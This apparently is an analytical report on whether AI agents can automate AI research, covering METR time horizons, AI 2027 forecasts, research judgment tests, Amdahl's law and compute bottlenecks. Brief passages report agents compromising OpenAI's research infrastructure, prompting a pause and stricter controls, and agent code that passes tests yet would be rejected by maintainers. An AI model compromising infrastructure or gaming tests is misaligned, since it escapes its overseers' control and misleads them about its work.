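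The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that people's ability to do a task doesn't depend much on its length. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor one can write neither. If models are missing one general skill, their success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer once they start to acquire it. Lifland expects this but told AXRP that it didn't seem to be happening yet. Models are getting better at long tasks, but nobody has shown that a single missing skill holds them back.

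### Premise 3: From long tasks to whole projects

Whether an agent that can work for weeks can take over a research project depends on which tasks the project involves. O\*NET's task descriptions are too coarse to help. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes more than 60 narrower tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning names as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

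Epoch AI's ratings don't cover task length, so the lengths and difficulties below are rough judgments based on the kind of work:

| Category | Example | Likely length | Main difficulty apart from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose whether to scale up a new training recipe | Hours | There is little evidence, and a mistake shows up late |
| Design | Plan an experiment to test an idea | Hours to days | Finding a comparison that would settle the question |
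| Build | Write the code for an experiment | Days to weeks | Large codebases |
| Run | Watch a training run and fix problems | Weeks, with little work on most days | Noticing a rare fault in time |
| Analyze | Work out what a result means | Hours to days | Telling a real effect from a faulty set-up |
| Communicate | Write a memo on the main findings | Hours | Knowing what readers need |

Building is the only category made up mostly of long tasks. Running also takes weeks, but an agent could do much of it as a series of short checks. Deciding what to work on can take an afternoon, and a longer horizon wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at it.

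Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI described their own work in much the same way. They said that coming up with hypotheses is fast and implementing them is slow, but that both are crucial. Six of eight expected that an AI that could solve the test tasks under discussion on its own would automate a substantial fraction of their hours. Agents that can work alone for long periods could therefore take over most of the working hours in a research project while still leaving crucial parts, such as coming up with hypotheses, to people.

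The list could also describe the wrong work. Epoch AI notes that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For example, agents that can read each other's records may not need memos.

### AI 2027's coding milestone

*AI 2027* treats coding as a separate milestone from research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, when the company uses 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers. These agents would carry out experiments, but the definition doesn't require them to think of experiments or choose between them. Lifland's newer model uses a weaker milestone, an *automated coder*, which only has to be able to replace the company's human programmers.

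To forecast when the milestone will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon it requires at an 80 percent success rate. Jurkovic's estimate was a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. Lifland's was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Both estimates refer to task lengths on tests like METR's, and Lifland set his high partly because real work is harder than the test tasks.

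Both also departed from simple extrapolation by giving a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. Lifland now gives a 90 percent chance of some acceleration of this kind, measured against computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time. He reasons that an agent needs many new skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but few to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks.

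A 27-hour horizon corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80 percent success. The table shows when that figure would reach the required length, starting from November 2026:

| Required horizon at 80% success | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Jurkovic's low end) | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's estimate) | July 2028 | March 2028 |
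| 10 years (Lifland's estimate) | June 2030 | January 2029 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's high end) | July 2032 | June 2029 |

The disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by five years if growth is steady, but by only two if doublings keep getting shorter, because the horizon then becomes infinite after three years. We can't yet tell from measurements which column is right, since nobody has tested agents on tasks that take people years. Lifland accepts that the forecast depends on people's intuitions and calls this unavoidable until they agree on a better trend to extend.

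### Necessary but not sufficient

Lifland puts significantly more weight on a second method from the same forecast. It starts from an agent that does as well on RE-Bench as the best people and adds up the months of progress, at the 2024 pace, needed to close each remaining gap. Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch each estimated those months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
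|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the company's specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Share due to task length | 42% | 49% | 17% |

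The shares are approximate because the estimates are medians, which don't add up exactly. Still, the people best known for extending METR's trend thought task length accounted for less than half of the remaining gap, and their estimate covered only coding. FutureSearch's forecasters expected the lack of feedback to take longer to overcome than task length. One reason they gave was that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that works by trying things until its score goes up would struggle on a project that has no score.

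Lifland's own estimate for feedback ranged from less than a month to almost four years. He thought an agent that could manage long projects would probably learn to cope with vague ones, but he had repeatedly seen models improve on tests faster than they became useful. This gap is the most convincing objection to the third premise, because it applies even if horizons keep growing on METR's trend.

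### Research in short pieces

Some people doubt that automating research requires long horizons. A company could build a *harness*, software that splits up a project, saves notes and test results, and gives each piece to a fresh agent. Invertedpassion argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already happening because agents speed up every part of the training process.

One example is making practice tasks for models. A company might build a simulated office, with documents, spreadsheets and a definition of success, where a model learns to plan the purchase of a foreign firm. AI developers buy thousands of these environments, and agents can help make them, starting with interviewing a human expert. Each environment is a small, separate job, so if an agent makes a bad one, the others still work.

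Other research, such as debugging a large training system, is harder to divide because each fix depends on the earlier ones. A harness can record those fixes, but someone still has to notice which ones matter. Todd also proposed splitting up long projects, so the disagreement is largely about whether each piece can take hours or must take weeks.

Recent events suggest that AI can speed up AI research by doing shorter pieces of work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Public agents then had horizons of about a day, far short of the several weeks in the third premise. But this doesn't show that a harness can replace researchers, because Anthropic's staff were still coordinating the projects.

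### Premise 4: Thousands of copies

A company that has trained one good agent can run as many copies as it has chips for, but someone or something has to check what they produce. In GDPval, experts took 27 percent as long to check a piece of work as they would have taken to do it. At that rate, one researcher would need about 430 hours to check ten four-week projects. Todd's ten digital engineers would produce that much every month, or sooner if they worked faster than people. A researcher who did nothing but check could therefore keep up with fewer than four of them.

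Thousands of copies are therefore useful mainly on work that a computer can score, and the fourth premise is only as strong as the first. Copies also compete for the computing power that experiments need. Lifland roughly recalls that in his newer model, even unlimited coding labor speeds up research only by a factor of about 15 if the company's computing power and skill at choosing experiments stay the same.

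### Premise 5: When progress speeds itself up

Agents that speed up research don't necessarily accelerate progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. If AI makes researchers ten times faster but the next improvements take ten times as much work, progress is no faster than before.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first model contained this mistake. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast. Lifland corrected it in May 2025, which made the median date for a superhuman coder 13 months later in the model based on time horizons. The correction and some smaller changes together moved that date from August 2027 to February 2029.

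The newer model that Lifland described to AXRP compares two effects of better software. *Software efficiency* is how much a company gets out of the same chips. Each time it doubles, AI gets better at research, and research effort per month grows by a factor of 2ᵐ. But discoveries have also become harder, so the total effort since the field began has to grow by a factor of 2^β to reach the next doubling. It follows that:

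Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − m)

Progress speeds up by itself only if m is greater than β. In the simplest case, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many agents, which doubles research effort, so m is 1. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency requires less than a doubling of total research effort.

Small differences in β have very large effects. Suppose m is 1 and the first doubling takes four months:

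| β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19% shorter | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.3 | 23% longer | About 10 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so the first row describes an intelligence explosion and the last describes ordinary progress. The model holds the number of chips fixed, and more chips would speed up progress in all three rows.

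Nobody knows either number well. To estimate m, Lifland's group asked how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones at choosing and interpreting experiments. They then looked at how quickly AI had gone from typical to top human performance in other fields. They chose β to fit the history of AI since the early or mid-2010s. Both methods assume that the past is a good guide to research done by agents.

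Forecasts of the time from superhuman coders to the next milestone were just as uncertain. Lifland roughly recalled an estimate that people alone would need about three years to get from superhuman coders to AI that also matched the best researchers at choosing experiments. In *Timelines Forecast*, he estimated that superhuman coders would speed up progress by 2.5 to 40 times. Those three years of work would then take between four weeks and 14 months.

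Faster growth in time horizons is weak evidence that the loop has begun, because companies have also been adding chips and researchers rapidly. Lifland doesn't think they can sustain that pace into the 2030s, so horizons would probably grow more slowly unless agents compensated. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

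One can also accept that AI improves AI research and still reject the explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs and expects rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. In the equation above, that would mean β is at least as large as m.

### Abilities as broad as the economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think automating AI research requires abilities as broad as those the rest of the economy uses. On this view, an agent that can code for a month still can't run a laboratory, because researchers also negotiate for resources, judge other people's work and deal with unfamiliar situations. An AI with all those abilities could do most other office jobs too, so we should expect AI to transform much of the economy before or while it automates AI research.

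Patel thinks narrow agents could automate AI research first and then produce more general agents. GPT-6 already excels at mathematics without being good at everything, and the same could happen in AI research if it also has many checkable results. Epoch AI's categories suggest that each side is partly right, because building experiments is close to what today's agents do well, while deciding which ones to run requires broader judgment.

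Erdil now takes an intelligence explosion more seriously than he used to. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in April 2025, they expected transformative AI in 2045 or later and, according to Metacast, didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026, Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, and he told Patel there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. In this feedback loop, AI would keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is still 2040.

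Kokotajlo puts the chance of that loop at more than 50 percent and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. Erdil agrees that the loop could start, but he doesn't think anyone has good evidence that it would keep going for many orders of magnitude.

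## Research judgment when feedback is slow

An agent can write a week's worth of code for an experiment that wasn't worth running. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

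### The decisions involved

*Research judgment*, also called research taste, is the ability to choose which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Suppose a researcher suspects that removing repetitive web pages from the training data would improve a language model. A full-size training run would settle the question but might cost millions of dollars. A run on a tiny model costs a few hundred dollars, but removing the pages may help a tiny model without helping a large one. She has to choose a model size that she can afford to test and whose results are likely to hold for the full-size model.

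Five small runs then show no improvement, and she has to decide whether to try a stricter filter or give up. The sixth run shows a gain of 2 percent. The filter may have worked, the gain may be due to chance, or the filter may have left pages in the training data that resemble the test. She can repeat the run and inspect the data, but only if she suspects something is wrong.

Agents have made mistakes in research judgment. OpenAI's o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs on METR's tasks, and GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own setup for a discovery in Epoch AI's pilot experiment. Decisions like these don't take long to make. A project that takes an hour of deciding what to do and a week of coding counts as a week-long task, so an agent's time horizon mostly reflects whether it can do the coding.

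### Why training favors checkable work

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America explains.

Research provides much less feedback than software tasks with automated tests. If a set of tests takes 30 seconds to run, one copy of a practice task can return almost 3,000 results a day, while a research direction that takes six months to evaluate returns two a year. Those two results are also harder to learn from, because a good idea can fail due to a bug and a weak one can succeed by luck. Nobody finds out how the ideas the researcher turned down would have worked out.

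Even in software, code that passes its tests isn't always good. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the benchmark's tests. A model trained to pass tests learns the maintainers' other standards only as far as the tests reflect them.

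### Where progress has sped up

The clearest evidence that AI improves faster on work that can be checked comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI ability, then compared how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: Epoch AI's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit overall used separate straight lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

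All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same acceleration. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training.

WeirdML suggests only that models improve fastest under the conditions they train in. It doesn't show that judgment is falling behind, because WeirdML is scored by a computer too. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect. None of the four measures covers work that is hard to score, so progress on such work could have accelerated undetected.

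Agents also have much shorter time horizons on the work AI companies give them than on benchmarks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a calculation that the author and investor Ramez Naam made from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the time horizon on real tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives roughly 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Judgment can explain only part of this gap, because the companies' tasks also depend on local knowledge that benchmark tasks don't require.

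### METR's judgment tests

METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is realistic research work. A good design has to measure something that matters, and nobody can confirm that by running a program.

Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also quote METR's grades, which are more informative. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". The staff's verdict and the grades may not conflict, because a design can just clear a bar without being one a research group would choose to spend weeks on. The better grades suggest models are improving on at least this kind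 of hard-to-score work.

It is much harder to say how fast they are improving. The distance between ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be measured the way a doubling in time horizon can. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The ratings also rely on a bar set by staff rather than a comparison with other people. Human researchers presumably also propose many evaluations that never get used.

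The other test did compare models with people at rating philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR (2026) had used LMCA to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, alongside Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

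*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA, which contains 560 short texts that each take a position on a subject such as decision theory or the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. For example, the position might be that AI companies should pause training, and the argument against it that their rivals would carry on. Experts may never agree on whether to pause, but they can often agree on whether the argument is correct and how much it weakens the case for pausing.

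Experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including correctness, strength and how central it is to the position. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree, so even an ideal judge would score about 85. The best models were well below that in August.

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with Cooper. That can't fully explain the models' lower scores, because other experts agreed with one another much more closely than the models agreed with them. But the raters discussed large disagreements and revised their ratings, so they probably agreed more than they would have if they had rated independently.

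LMCA makes up 60 percent of a broader index, on which Claude Opus 5 led in August with 73.6 points out of a realistic maximum of about 91. The index also includes multiple-choice questions on decision theory, which have right answers, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly. Models can therefore reason very well about an abstract subject and still be noticeably worse than experts at weighing arguments about such subjects.

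Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. This difference doesn't imply that judgment is improving more slowly, because a score with a maximum of 100 can't keep doubling, and exponential growth in horizons also appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about mid-2027.

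If they do, models will be about as good as experts at judging an argument someone else has written. Researchers also have to notice questions nobody has asked, and LMCA doesn't test that. Philosophy is an imperfect stand-in for AI research in another way, because an AI researcher's sense of what will work comes largely from having run many experiments.

Expert ratings might also provide a training reward sooner than the results of a research program can. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether the LMCA ratings can improve models as well as test them. But such ratings take a lot of work. To check about 50 arguments, four to six people rated each one and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. A model trained on these ratings would also learn what experts find convincing, which isn't always true.

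### Predicting what researchers will do next

Another way to test judgment is to compare models' choices with those of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and had them propose new projects in four research areas. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026.

The models reached about 26 percent of the human level in matching the literature that the real papers cited, and 18 percent in matching the papers' ideas. They rarely arrived at the concrete approaches and plans that researchers went on to pursue. They had less trouble finding a direction. As a group, they could cite as wide a range of work as the human researchers and take up the same tasks and methods.

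This suggests that AI may still need help with the details after a person has chosen the direction, contrary to a common view. In the data-filtering example, the models might well have suggested improving the training data, but not the particular filter or the comparison that would show whether it worked.

However, matching later papers is only a rough sign of good judgment. A fashionable idea that leads nowhere could score well, and a proposal better than anything published in 2026 would get no credit for its originality. Researchers also choose projects partly based on their colleagues' work and the equipment they have. Zhong and colleagues therefore show that models choose differently from people, but showing that they choose worse would require experiments.

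### Trading better choices for more experiments

Judgment matters less if an agent can test many more ideas than a human researcher. Suppose one in five of the researcher's ideas works and only one in twenty of the agent's, but the agent can test 40 ideas in the time the researcher tests 10. Each can expect two successes, and the chance of at least one is nearly the same, 89 percent for the researcher and 87 percent for the agent.

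METR, quoted by Cooper and colleagues, describes agents as "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to check and many approaches are easy to try. Some AI research is close to this kind of problem. One example is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, METR's restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Strong results on it were one of the main reasons METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

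The agent loses its advantage when experiments are expensive, because it has to pay for four times as many:

Cost per success = (cost of preparing an experiment + cost of running it) / success rate

Suppose the researcher's time costs $2,000 per experiment and the agent's costs $100:

| Cost of running one experiment | Researcher's cost per success | Agent's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,500 | $4,000 |
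| $1,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $202,000 |

The agent is cheaper only when an experiment costs less than about $530. Making the agent free would raise that threshold only to about $670, but doubling its success rate to one in ten would raise it to $1,800. For a company whose experiments use a lot of computing power, better judgment is therefore worth much more than cheaper agents, even before counting any limit on how many experiments its chips can run.

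More experiments also help less when results are hard to score. Suppose every idea that works looks like a success, but so does one in ten of the ideas that don't. The researcher's 10 experiments produce two real successes and an average of 0.8 false ones. The agent's 40 produce two real successes and an average of 3.8 false ones, so about two thirds of its apparent successes are false. If there is no automatic score, someone has to examine all 40 results, which takes 20 working days at half a day each.

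The example also assumes that the agent's ideas are equally likely to work on every project. Agents often succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another, and the success of their research ideas could vary across projects in the same way. If one in ten of the agent's ideas worked on half of its projects and none worked on the rest, it would still average two successes per project. But its chance of at least one success on a randomly chosen project would fall from 87 percent to 49 percent. Running 400 experiments instead of 40 would not help on the projects where none of its ideas work.

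An agent could make up for some of its poor choices by predicting which ideas will work before it runs them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests this ability by having a model read about two ideas and predict which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Some of the ideas came from 35 that language researchers had already tried. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on such comparisons led small models with 8 billion parameters to make better predictions than the leading models.

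That result matters because old papers already contain the outcomes of thousands of experiments, so a model can practice on them without waiting for new experiments. Published results are a biased sample, since researchers are less likely to write up ideas that failed, but the models also did fairly well on benchmarks from outside the field they had trained on.

Even moderately good predictions could help a lot. Suppose a model is shown one idea that works and one that fails, and picks the working one 75 percent of the time. For each experiment, the agent comes up with 16 ideas, has the model compare them in a knockout tournament, and runs only the winner. If the prediction errors are independent, the share of the agent's experiments that succeed rises from 5 percent to about 22 percent, slightly above the researcher's share. A model would probably repeat the same mistakes, so the real gain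 would be smaller. Both studies also take the goal as given and compare ideas for reaching it. An agent could pick the best of 16 data filters and still not know whether filtering the data was the right problem to work on.

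## Waiting time, fixed sequences and limited compute

Even an agent that always chose the right experiment would have to wait for the result. Suppose a researcher takes two hours to start a training run, leaves it for three weeks, and spends three hours on the results. The task takes three weeks but involves only five hours of work. Task length usually counts only the work, and the hackathon team that timed O\*NET's tasks deliberately excluded waiting time. An agent's time horizon therefore can't be used to estimate how soon such a project can finish.

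Three things can hold up agents even when they are fast, numerous and good at the work:

| Limit | Example | Do more agents help? | Do more chips help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | Each experiment depends on the result of the one before | No | Only if they are faster chips |
| Waiting on the world | A supplier takes a week to reply | No | No |
| Scarce computing power | Fifty experiments are ready, but there are chips for five | Only by choosing or designing experiments better | Yes |

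A long training run faces more than one of these limits. Adding chips can shorten the run only up to a point, because each update to the model builds on the previous one.

Few tests of agents include such limits, but *TasteVal* (2026) does. It tests research judgment by having an agent decide what to try while a separate coding agent does the programming. The first agent has 120 hours in total, 40 hours on one H100 chip, and a tool that lets it pause until an experiment finishes. If it uses the chip continuously from the start, it runs out of computing power with two thirds of the time left.

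### Amdahl's law

How much a project gains from faster agents depends on how much of the project they speed up. Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computers, gives the relationship:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here S is the speedup of the whole project, f is the share of the original time spent on the work being sped up, and k is how many times faster that work gets.

Take a research project that lasts eight weeks:

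| Stage | Weeks at first | Coding and analysis 10 times faster | Experiments 10 times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Running experiments | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Meetings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Speedup | | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Coding and analysis take up half of the project, so f is 0.5, and making them ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Agents that did them a hundred times faster would save less than three more days, because the other stages still take four weeks. With the tenfold speedup, running experiments accounts for 45 percent of the time, up from 25 percent. If experiments also become ten times faster, f rises to 0.75 and the project takes 2.6 weeks, with planning and meetings taking more than three quarters of that time.

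Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science as a whole. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, science speeds up by a factor of 1.65, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, partly because it assumes the bottlenecks stay the same.

Researchers would probably change which steps they do and how much of each. Suppose half of the two weeks of experiments goes to repeating runs that failed because of bugs. If coding took little time, the researcher could test the code much more thoroughly beforehand and avoid most of those failures. The project would then take about 3.4 weeks instead of 4.4, without faster chips.

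Cunningham (2025) shows that Amdahl's law gives the smallest possible speedup, which applies when no task can replace another. If the faster tasks could fully replace the slower ones, the whole project would go ten times as fast. The speedup in the example is therefore between 1.8 and 10, depending on how far coding and analysis can make up for fewer experiments.

The law also describes how soon one project finishes, not how many projects a researcher finishes in a year. The researcher is busy for six of the original eight weeks and free while the experiments run. Faster coding and analysis cut the busy time to 2.4 weeks. A researcher who always starts another project during the wait could then complete 2.5 times as many projects as before, if there are enough chips to run all the experiments. Overlapping projects this way helps little if each one depends on the results of the last.

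### The critical path

A project's *critical path* is its longest chain of dependent steps, and the project takes at least as long as that chain, however many agents work on it. Suppose an agent has to clean some data (four days), train a model on them (seven days), write a test (three days) and run the test on the model (one day). The steps add up to 15 days, but the agent can write the test while the model trains. The critical path is cleaning the data, training the model and running the test, which takes 12 days.

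Having a second agent write the test would save no time. Cleaning the data ten times faster would shorten the project to 8.4 days, and several agents might manage that if they could divide the data between them. Almost all of the remaining time would then be training.

Parallel agents help most when there are many independent things to try. If a company wants to compare 20 data filters and each needs a week of training, it can have all the results in a week, given enough chips. If the researchers need each result to design the next filter, the same 20 runs take 20 weeks.

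A company can sometimes shorten such a chain by running the next experiment for every possible result in advance. Suppose three experiments have to follow one another and each has four possible outcomes. The company could run the first experiment, all four versions of the second and all 16 versions of the third at the same time. It would finish three times as fast but run 21 experiments instead of 3. For a chain of ten experiments, it would have to run about 350,000. Parallel agents can save time this way on short chains if computing power is plentiful, but not on long ones.

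Economic models of AI research usually leave this problem out by assuming that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the counterexample of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

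Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, but a hundred copies of one model may all have the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

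Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but argues that past data can't show when, because the limits of working in parallel seldom mattered while researchers were scarce. To measure those limits, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, for a fixed period and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

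### Waiting on the world

Drug development involves much longer waits than software. A trial that checks whether patients are still free of cancer after five years takes at least five years, however quickly someone designed the drug. A company can recruit patients at many hospitals at once, which shortens recruitment but not the five-year follow-up. It also has to run small safety trials before it gives the drug to thousands of people, so it can't run all the trials at the same time.

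Suppose it takes three years to find a drug and seven to get it through trials and approval. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3, a speedup of about 1.4 times. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are twice as likely to work, because a company would need half as many trials for each success. It might also find an early sign in patients' blood that reliably predicts who will relapse, which would shorten the trials.

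The same AI can therefore have very different effects in different fields. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* traces the difference to three features of a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A time horizon helps estimate the first two at most.

Some dangers of AI involve less waiting than the defenses against them. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

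AI companies wait mainly for their largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends three months developing a model and then three months training it. If agents made development ten times faster, the cycle would fall from 6 months to 3.3 months. The company could avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far either approach can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow AI progress.

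Companies also have to wait for safety decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. Some research continued under stricter controls, but faster coding would have done little to speed up the paused projects.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

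Computing power is scarce even inside the largest AI companies. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, although each of its researchers has been running more experiments. In August, new security rules cut the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra class of models by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, which suggests that OpenAI had plenty of other work waiting for chips.

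Agents also compete with experiments for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July announcement that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

If a company can't get more chips, its gains from extra agents depend on whether research labor can replace experiments. A researcher who designs a better comparison may need one training run instead of five, but nobody can avoid testing ideas entirely. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ:

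σ = % change in computing power per researcher / % change in pay relative to the price of computing power

If researchers' pay rises 10 percent relative to the price of computing power and the company responds by using 5 percent more computing power per researcher, σ is 0.5. When σ is above 1, the company can largely replace one input with the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one without the other eventually achieves almost nothing.

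The standard formula for combining the two inputs shows how large the difference is. Let K be computing power and L research labor, set both to 1 today, and give them equal weight. The speed of research is then:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If K stays at 1, adding labor has these effects on speed:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
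|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The top row matches the eight-week project because the formula with σ at 0.5 is the same as Amdahl's law with f at 0.5. Ten times the labor speeds up research by almost the same amount for any σ from 0.71 to 1, but unlimited labor would make research six times as fast at 0.71 and infinitely fast at 1. We therefore can't tell how much a thousand times as many agents would speed up research by measuring how much today's agents do.

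Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got two conflicting estimates.

Their first model counts computing power directly. Its price fell steeply compared with pay, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. This estimate implies that labor can easily replace computing power. The second model counts how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without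 running more of these large experiments would add nothing.

The data can't show which model is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would change the estimates of σ only if the error varied over time.

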